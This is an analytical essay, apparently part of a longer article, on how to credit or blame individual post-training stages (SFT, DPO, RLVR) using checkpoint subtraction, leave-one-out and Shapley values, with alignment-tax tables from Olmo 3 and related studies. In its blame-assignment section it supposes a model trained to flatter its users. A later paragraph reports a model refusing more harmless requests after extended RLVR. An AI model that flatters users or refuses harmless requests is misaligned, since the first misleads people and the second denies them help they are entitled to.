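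This happened on LiveCodeBench in the four-way Olmo 3 comparison. RLVR added 2.9 points without DPO and subtracted 1.7 with it, so its Shapley share is +0.6. A developer who kept every stage with a positive share would have kept RLVR, even though the model scored higher on this benchmark before RLVR ran. Moehle and colleagues suggest that investors consider dropping features with negative shares, but a negative average likewise doesn't show that a feature hurts the portfolio they hold.

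### Is the order of stages arbitrary?

Order dependence also occurs outside language models. Mei and Lin explain that when a bank's loss forecast changes, analysts often replace one input at a time (the loan portfolio, the economic scenario, the models) and record how the forecast moves at each step. The steps of every such "walk" add up to the total change, but different walks give different credit to the same input. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) notes that there is no mathematical reason to prefer one order over another, and that averaging over all of them is a popular remedy.

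In medicine, *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies how a diabetes drug reduces deaths through its effects on heart attacks and other events. The effect of changing one risk from its placebo level to its level under the drug depends on which other risks have already changed. The effects along separate paths to death therefore don't generally add up to the drug's total effect.

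Training differs from these cases because its stages have a usual order, with SFT before DPO and DPO before RLVR. One could argue that this order makes checkpoint subtraction the right rule. Some financial analysts defend sequential attribution in the same way, because a fund often decides how to divide its money between sectors before it picks stocks.

I think this argument works only for stages that a developer cannot leave out. Even with a fixed training order, a developer can skip DPO and run RLVR directly on the SFT checkpoint, so the gain from RLVR without DPO is a real alternative, not just a step in a calculation. But SFT is sometimes necessary. In Liu and colleagues' study of value preferences, the models could not take the test without it, so it makes more sense to use the SFT checkpoint as the baseline and divide only the later change between DPO and GRPO. Even then, the finished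 model differed depending on whether DPO or GRPO ran first, so there are two totals to divide, one for each order.

The Shapley value can also depend on the order of the stages if it is calculated separately for each release. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, show that the shares for two successive changes need not add up to the shares for the combined change. Suppose a company had introduced the warm-up in one release and the adapted teacher in the next. Calculating the Shapley value for each release would give the warm-up 6.1 points and the teacher adaptation 8.5. Calculating it once for both changes together would give them 3.85 and 10.75.

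### The cost of every combination

A pipeline with n stages has 2ⁿ combinations of stages, even if their order is fixed. The pipeline's checkpoints cover n + 1 of them. The rest require more training, although starting several runs from the same checkpoint reduces the amount.

With SFT, DPO and RLVR, covering all eight combinations takes one SFT run, two DPO runs (from the base model and the SFT checkpoint) and four RLVR runs. The pipeline already includes one run of each stage, so four runs are extra. Leave-one-out takes three extra runs, because leaving out SFT means rerunning DPO and RLVR, leaving out DPO means rerunning RLVR, and leaving out RLVR needs no training at all. The general formulas are 2ⁿ − 1 − n extra runs for all combinations and n(n − 1)/2 for leave-one-out:

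| Stages | Combinations | Extra stage runs for leave-one-out | Extra stage runs for all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 11 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 26 |

For three stages, the full design needs only one more run than leave-one-out: RLVR straight from the base model. It still takes much more training time than the original pipeline, because three of its four extra runs are RLVR. These would add 45 days if each took the 15 days that RLVR originally took for the 7B Olmo 3 Think model. Allowing the stages to run in any order would raise the number of finished models from 8 to 16 for three stages, and from 16 to 65 for four. Each result also needs repeated runs to measure training noise.

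Investment firms can test combinations of features more easily than developers can test combinations of post-training stages, because each test is a simulation on past data rather than a training run. Moehle and colleagues' largest example has seven features and therefore 128 combinations. Even so, they consider exact calculation impractical beyond about ten features and recommend sampling the orders at random. Sampling doesn't help much with three stages, which have only six orders.

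Some combinations are also meaningless, however much compute is available. Mei and Lin require that every mixture of old and new inputs make economic sense and run in the forecasting system. They recommend treating two inputs that depend on each other as a single input. For Olmo 3, this would mean treating RLVR and its difficulty filter as one stage, because the filter selects prompts to suit the checkpoint that RLVR starts from.

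Mei and Lin also describe the Owen value, which averages only over orders that keep the members of a group together. Six components in three groups of two would need at most 32 combinations instead of 64. The Owen value is a different rule from the Shapley value. Its shares depend on the grouping, so Mei and Lin recommend choosing the groups before seeing any results.

### Can anyone estimate the missing runs?

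*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates how skipping a stage would affect the final model's performance, without retraining the model. For each update in the stage, the method uses a linear approximation of the later updates to calculate how much of the update's change to the model's parameters survives to the end of training. It multiplies that surviving change by the gradient of the final model's performance and adds up the results across the stage. In tests on image classification and toxic text detection, the method identified stages associated with spurious correlations, which are misleading patterns learned from the training data.

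Such estimates could greatly reduce the compute needed for leave-one-out, but they can't measure interactions because the estimate for removing two stages is always the sum of the estimates for removing each one. In Acikgoz and colleagues' experiment, the separate removals lowered performance by 10.1 points in total, while removing both changes together lowered it by 14.6. The method also assumes that skipping an earlier stage wouldn't change the data used in later updates. In RLVR it would, because the model writes its own answers.

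In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) present another way to reduce the number of training runs while still accounting for interactions. They train small models on some subsets of the data, then fit a compact formula that predicts the results for the other subsets. With 24 groups of training data, there are about 16.8 million subsets. One version of the formula, fitted to roughly a thousand of them (0.0061%), had 89% less squared error than a formula that gave each group a fixed contribution. This method suits dividing credit among many datasets within a stage, but it saves few runs for three whole stages, which have only eight combinations.

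### Reporting the interaction instead of dividing it

Nobody has to divide the credit at all. Heidari and colleagues' starting point is a formula with a separate term for every interaction. For the distillation experiment it is

score = 29.2 + 6.1w + 13.0t − 4.5wt,

where w is 1 if the student had a warm-up and t is 1 if the teacher was adapted. The four numbers reproduce all four scores, and a reader can calculate any row of the first table from them. The two Shapley shares don't allow this.

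Conditional gains are easier to read, if each is reported with its starting point. They also remain usable when some combinations are missing. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* tested SFT, DPO and GRPO in six of the eight possible combinations, but never used DPO and GRPO together. After SFT, DPO added 6.1 points and GRPO added 24.2, but these results aren't enough to calculate Shapley shares for all three stages. A complete set of scores for three stages gives 12 conditional gains, so a table of the eight scores is shorter and contains the same information.

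Liu and colleagues made the starting point easier to interpret by using balanced data in every stage before the last in most of their experiments. The model therefore usually reached the final stage without a strong preference for either demographic group, and the change during that stage shows its effect on a nearly neutral model.

### Which figure suits which decision?

A developer deciding whether to drop one stage needs the leave-one-out figure. In the distillation experiment, dropping the warm-up would lower the score by 1.6 points and save 75 steps of SFT. The 1.6-point difference is uncertain, because three repeats of the basic distillation run had a standard deviation of 0.63 points. If the other runs vary as much, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. For the last stage in a pipeline, checkpoint subtraction gives the same answer as leave-one-out without any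 extra training, because no later stage needs rerunning.

Leave-one-out figures apply to one removal at a time. If two stages are close substitutes, each can look worthless, but a developer who drops both will lose everything the two stages provided. It is safer to drop one and then measure the other again.

None of these rules shows where to add more compute, because they all give credit for a whole stage. Acikgoz and colleagues' teacher adaptation has a Shapley share of 10.75 points, more than any other part of the recipe they varied, but extending it further would probably gain little for the compute used. The first 50 steps of RLVR on the teacher raised the student's peak accuracy from about 33.6% to 38.5%, and the next 50 raised it to 42.2%. Teachers trained for 150 to 250 steps produced student peaks between 40.7% and 43.7%. The useful figure is the gain from slightly extending each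 stage of the current recipe, divided by the compute the extension takes.

Someone explaining a finished model has more methods to choose from. Checkpoint subtraction is the natural way to describe when the model's scores changed during training. The Shapley value is better for giving each stage a single number that doesn't depend on which stage ran first, as long as the conditional gains appear beside it.

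The choice matters most when assigning blame to a stage. Suppose SFT and RLVR were each enough to teach a model to flatter its users. Zhang and colleagues define a stage's accountability as the effect of skipping it, and by that definition neither stage is accountable, because skipping either one leaves the flattery in place. The Shapley value would give each stage half the blame. An auditor who removed only one stage at a time would clear both, and the next model trained with the same recipe would also flatter its users.

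## Why can per-stage figures for the alignment tax mislead?

Developers can divide a loss among stages just as they divide a gain. A table that says "SFT cost x points, DPO cost y, RLVR cost z" usually comes from checkpoint subtraction. Here is such a table for three benchmarks, using the scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for the released 7B Think checkpoints. Each score is a mean of three runs, and a negative cost is a gain:

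| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | DPO's cost | RLVR's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 2.0 | −2.7 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 2.0 | −12.3 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 | −2.8 | 2.4 |

SFT has no entry because calculating its alignment tax requires the base model's score on the same tests. Ettinger and colleagues tested base models partly by multiple choice, but post-trained models had to write out their answers. Subtracting one score from the other would mix SFT's effect with the effect of changing the test format.

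The figures correctly describe what happened in this pipeline, but they don't show that dropping DPO would recover 2 points on MATH and IFEval, or that DPO would lower another developer's scores by the same amount.

### Would dropping the stage recover the loss?

The table gives DPO's effect before RLVR has run, but the result of dropping DPO depends on DPO's effect when RLVR follows. Predicting that result from the table therefore gives an error equal to the interaction I.

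The four-way Olmo 3 comparison shows this effect on IFEval. DPO lowered the score from 77.9 to 75.9. After 1,000 steps of RLVR from each checkpoint, the model without DPO scored 82.8 and the model with it scored 82.3. Dropping DPO would have raised the final score by only 0.5 points, instead of the 2.0 points lost at the DPO stage. RLVR may have closed most of the gap because it trained instruction following directly. About 30,000 of its 105,000 prompts contained precise instructions, some of the same types as IFEval's, and a program checked whether the model had followed them.

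The 2.0-point loss is nearly three times the standard deviation expected from evaluation noise, so it is probably real. The 0.5-point difference comes from two single runs and has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the data are consistent with a lasting loss of either zero or 2 points.

On the ten benchmarks in that comparison, the table would list losses from DPO on three: 2.0 points on IFEval, 0.4 on BigBenchHard and 0.1 on MMLU. A developer who dropped DPO to avoid these losses would have raised the finished model's score by 0.5 points on IFEval, but lowered it by 3.6 points on BigBenchHard, 0.5 on MMLU and 2.2 on the ten-benchmark average.

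On GPQA, RLVR lowered the SFT model's score from 45.8 to 42.7 but raised the DPO model's from 48.6 to 50.2. This reversal may be noise, because GPQA is the noisiest benchmark that Ettinger and colleagues measured, with a standard deviation of 1.48 points for a single run. If all four scores come from single runs, each change has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The loss of 3.1 is then 1.5 standard deviations from zero, and the gain of 1.6 is 0.8. If the scores before RLVR are means of three runs, as they appear to be, these figures rise to 1.8 and 0.9.

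The two changes differ by 4.7 points, which is the interaction described earlier. Noise alone would produce a gap at least this large 5% to 11% of the time, so finding one among ten benchmarks is unsurprising. In the released model's longer run from the DPO checkpoint, RLVR lowered the GPQA score by 2.4 points, so it may well lower the score by a few points from either starting checkpoint.

MATH has the opposite problem, because the scores are precise but one of them is missing. DPO lowered the score from 94.4 to 92.4, a fall of about ten times its standard deviation, and RLVR then raised it by 2.7 points to 95.1. Ettinger and colleagues did not include MATH in the four-way comparison, so nobody knows what the SFT model would have scored after RLVR alone. If the two stages don't interact, it would have scored 94.4 + 2.7 = 97.1, and DPO lowered the final score by 2 points. This seems unlikely,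 since the best score among the models they compare, including several with 32 billion parameters or more, is 96.7. If the missing score is 95.1, DPO made no difference to the final score, and if it is lower, DPO helped. DPO therefore probably lowered the final score by less than 2 points, if it lowered it at all.

### Would the stage cost the same in another pipeline?

Ettinger and colleagues put four Olmo 3 models through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. The same stage often had different effects on them:

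| Change in score | 7B Think | 32B Think | 7B Instruct | 32B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, MATH | −2.0 | +0.3 | +14.5 | +12.2 |
| DPO, IFEval | −2.0 | −3.3 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| DPO, PopQA (factual questions) | +3.9 | +3.9 | +4.2 | +4.8 |
| RLVR, GPQA | −2.4 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| RLVR, AlpacaEval | +1.5 | −4.4 | −2.4 | −9.9 |
| RLVR, PopQA | −1.0 | −5.1 | −6.6 | −3.5 |

Some effects do carry over between pipelines. DPO raised PopQA by about 4 points in every pipeline, and RLVR always lowered it, by 1.0 to 6.6 points. But a developer who saw only the 7B Think results would expect DPO to lower MATH scores, even though it added more than 12 points to both Instruct models. Those models had scored only 65.1 and 74.4 after SFT, so they had much more room to improve.

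How far RLVR lowers a model's AlpacaEval score depends on what else is in the training data and on when training stops. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7B model with RLVR on precise instructions alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. Adding other kinds of prompts, including chat, prevented the fall. The 32B Think model's AlpacaEval score had dropped 4.4 points after 750 steps of RLVR and 9.5 points after 2,300.

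Even the figure for a single model can be uncertain. Ettinger and colleagues report the 32B Think model's IFEval scores twice, and the drop after DPO is 3.3 points in one version and 1.4 in the other.

Stages with the same label can differ greatly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which compares 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, describes the 7B Instruct and Think models as products of the same reinforcement learning stage. But Ettinger and colleagues list 450 steps on about 172,000 prompts for Instruct, and 1,400 steps on about 105,000 prompts for Think. The maximum answer length was 8,192 tokens for Instruct and four times that for Think.

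### The cost in output breadth

Post-training can also make a model's answers less varied, which matters for tasks such as writing stories. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) measures this loss with the branching factor, e raised to the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 4 means the model's choices are as spread out as an even choice among four tokens at every step.

On a story-writing task, the branching factor of OLMo 2 fell as follows:

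| Model | Drop from SFT | Drop from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

SFT looks like the main cause of the loss in branching factor at 7B, and DPO at 13B. The total loss depends on the baseline for each percentage. If each is relative to the checkpoint before the stage, the 7B model kept 0.577 × 0.795 = 46% of its original branching factor and lost 54%. If both are relative to the base model, it lost 42.3% + 20.5% = 62.8%. For the 13B model, the corresponding totals are 37% and 41%. The ranking of the two stages is the same either way.

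This shows that SFT does not always reduce breadth more than DPO, even within one model family. It doesn't show that model size caused the reversal, because the DPO stages also trained on different data. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), both models used the same SFT mixture of 939,104 prompts, but their preference data included responses sampled from separate development models at each size.

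In another of Yang's comparisons, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT, then to 2.17 after DPO or 2.19 after reinforcement learning with PPO. The choice between DPO and PPO hardly mattered there, because most of the drop had already happened during SFT.

With other measures of breadth, the loss appears at different stages. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 checkpoints and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. The answers were already very similar after SFT, and DPO and RLVR made them only slightly more so. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions the model's internal representations spread across. In the Tülu 3.1 checkpoints, that spread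 grew during SFT and DPO and shrank during RLVR. They also report that RLVR reduced the diversity of the model's answers.

These results are compatible. A model can have fewer likely next tokens without its answers becoming more alike in meaning, and its internal representations can spread out while its answers become less varied. But a column headed "diversity lost" would show the loss at different stages depending on the measure.

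The measured effect of SFT also depends on how a researcher prompts the base model. Fortier and colleagues found that some prompts made base models converge on the same few ideas as instruction-tuned ones. Yang found that starting a base model's answer with a few words in the style of an aligned model quickly lowered its branching factor. Such prompts lower the "before" score, so SFT appears to cause a smaller drop even though the trained model is the same.

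### Do these studies show what each stage caused?

Comparisons of released checkpoints are observational, so they can't isolate the effect of a stage. Li and colleagues write that SFT and DPO "drive" the expansion of representations and that RLVR "induces" compression. The Tülu comparison doesn't support such causal claims about the methods in general, because the stages ran in only one order, each on one set of data.

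Fortier and colleagues' stage comparison is also observational. It leaves out the base models, so it can't show how much similarity SFT added. To test what SFT does, they separately fine-tuned an 8B Llama base model on 950 ordinary examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which were about the five topics they later tested. For four of those topics, the model still favoured one particular comparison.

Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When they added the metaphor the model already favoured most, it appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. When they added an unlikely one, such as comparing time to a sandwich, the model didn't learn it, and 48% of its metaphors about time still used a river. The researchers conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it.

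They controlled the SFT data, so they can say it caused these differences. But "not introduce" is too strong, because the model did learn the unlikely metaphor for time when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. They also infer that the convergence comes from pretraining. This is plausible, since base models show it too, but they didn't vary the pretraining data.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes bolder causal claims, about errors made with high confidence. It tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 22,267 factual questions and counted a wrong answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each and the tuned models made 560 to 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

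Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights instead of the chat format. To separate the two, they also gave the tuned models plain prompts without the chat format:

| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

With plain prompts, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the weights clearly matter. But this accounts for only 51%, 15% and 34% of the extra errors. The rest appeared when the chat format was added. Splitting the increase properly would take a fourth score, from the base model with the chat format, and Huang and colleagues don't report one. It is the same gap that released checkpoints leave for DPO and RLVR. (One could still blame post-training for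 much of the remainder, because that is when a model learns to respond to the chat format.)

Huang and colleagues also follow a Llama 3.1 8B model from base through SFT, DPO and RLVR. They describe SFT as reducing entropy and preference training as widening the gap between the top answer's score and the scores of the other answers. This is a reasonable description of that pipeline, but it does not show how many confident errors DPO would cause after a different SFT stage, or how many would remain if the developer skipped DPO and ran RLVR.

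One of their experiments does show that the form of the DPO loss affects confident errors under long training. They trained Mistral-7B for several epochs with either ordinary DPO or a version that limits how far the gap can widen. The limit reduced confident errors by up to 35.3%, or 850 errors. The experiment doesn't measure how much a DPO stage harms the model in total, which would require a comparison with no DPO.

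### One stage, very different costs

A single figure per stage also hides differences between tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4B Qwen model with DPO eight times from the same SFT checkpoint, using a different random seed each time. The model then did three kinds of task based on company filings, with 160 test items for each:

| Task | Average change after DPO |
|---|---|
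| Extraction (copy three details from a passage) | −0.55 points |
| JSON (write a structured request to a tool) | −3.52 points |
| Routing (reply with one of five labels) | −30 points |

The average loss of 11.4 points does not describe the loss on any of the three tasks well. The model is unusable for routing, but a developer who needs only extraction could ignore the tax.

Yuan decided before the main experiment to treat any change of less than 5 points in either direction as negligible. To pass, the 90% confidence interval had to lie entirely within that range. Extraction passed, which is stronger evidence of a negligible change than a non-significant difference, because a non-significant difference may only mean that the experiment was too small. JSON did not pass because its interval was too wide once it included the uncertainty from the choice of test items.

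The preference data may explain the pattern. Most of the pairs trained the model to produce long, detailed answers rather than shortened ones, but a routing answer is a single label. Yuan suggests that performance drops more on tasks whose format is further from the preferred style, but did not measure how far each task's format was from that style, and three tasks are too few to test the idea. The extraction passages often came from the same companies and filing sections as the preference data, which may have protected extraction performance.

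Strict scoring can make a change in wording look like a severe alignment tax. Partway through training, the models began writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Average extraction accuracy was 61.6% under exact matching, but 98.8% when the scorer accepted both forms.

The training loss also included an SFT term that kept the preferred responses likely. Yuan didn't run DPO without that term or add any stage after DPO, so the 30-point loss, though well measured, is conditional on this one recipe. RLVR on routing questions might reverse much of it.

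Averages can hide trade-offs in safety too. When Ettinger and colleagues extended RLVR on the 32B Think model, its average safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. On one test in that average, the model refused 71.7% of harmful requests, up from 25.6%, but it answered only 92.3% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from 99.7%.

One response to such trade-offs is to report side effects relative to the intended gain. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, train or prompt models to express a target value, such as security, more or less strongly. They then divide the average change in each of the other values by the size of the change in the target. They also find that methods with similar gains on the target can differ in how closely the values move together.

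The ratio of side effect to gain makes strong and weak methods easier to compare, but it becomes unstable when the gain is small. The gains in Chen and Shen's prompting experiments ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. With a side effect of 0.05, the ratio would be 2.5 for the smallest gain and 0.06 for the largest. Reporting the benefit and the side effect separately is safer.

### When is a per-stage table good enough?

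Per-stage tables take little extra work, since developers usually save a checkpoint after each stage and only have to test it. The figures add up to the total change and show when each loss appeared, so a developer knows where to start looking for a cause. For the last stage, the listed loss is also what the developer would recover by dropping that stage.

When interactions between stages are small, the table gives a good approximation of what an earlier stage contributes to the final model. On Olmo 3's ten-benchmark average, the interaction is only −0.4 points, so the table's 2.6-point gain for DPO is close to the 2.2 points the model would lose without DPO. The approximation is much worse on individual benchmarks, where alignment taxes usually appear.

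A few additions would prevent most of the wrong inferences. Here is what a fuller entry could look like for DPO's cost on IFEval in the 7B Think pipeline:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Think SFT checkpoint, which scored 77.9 |
| Cost right after the stage | 2.0 points |
| Later stages | RLVR, partly on instructions like those in IFEval |
| Cost after a rerun without the stage | 0.5 points, after 1,000 steps of RLVR |
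| Evaluation noise (standard deviation) | About 0.7 points for the 2.0 and 1.2 for the 0.5 |
| Training runs | One for each combination of stages |
| Effect on other benchmarks | Listed separately, with gains as well as losses |

The number of test runs should depend on the benchmark. If one run has standard deviation σ and the developer averages r runs of each checkpoint, the measured alignment tax has a standard deviation of σ√(2/r). Measuring the tax to within 1 point with 95% confidence takes 17 runs of each checkpoint on GPQA, six on IFEval and one on MATH. These counts account only for evaluation noise, so a claim about the recipe, rather than one set of checkpoints, also requires repeating the training.

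The rerun takes the most compute, but a developer doesn't need one for every stage. The best stage to test is one whose listed tax is large enough that the developer might drop it. If that stage is DPO, the rerun only requires running RLVR again from the SFT checkpoint. This run can be shorter than the original, as long as the developer compares it with the DPO model after the same number of RLVR steps.
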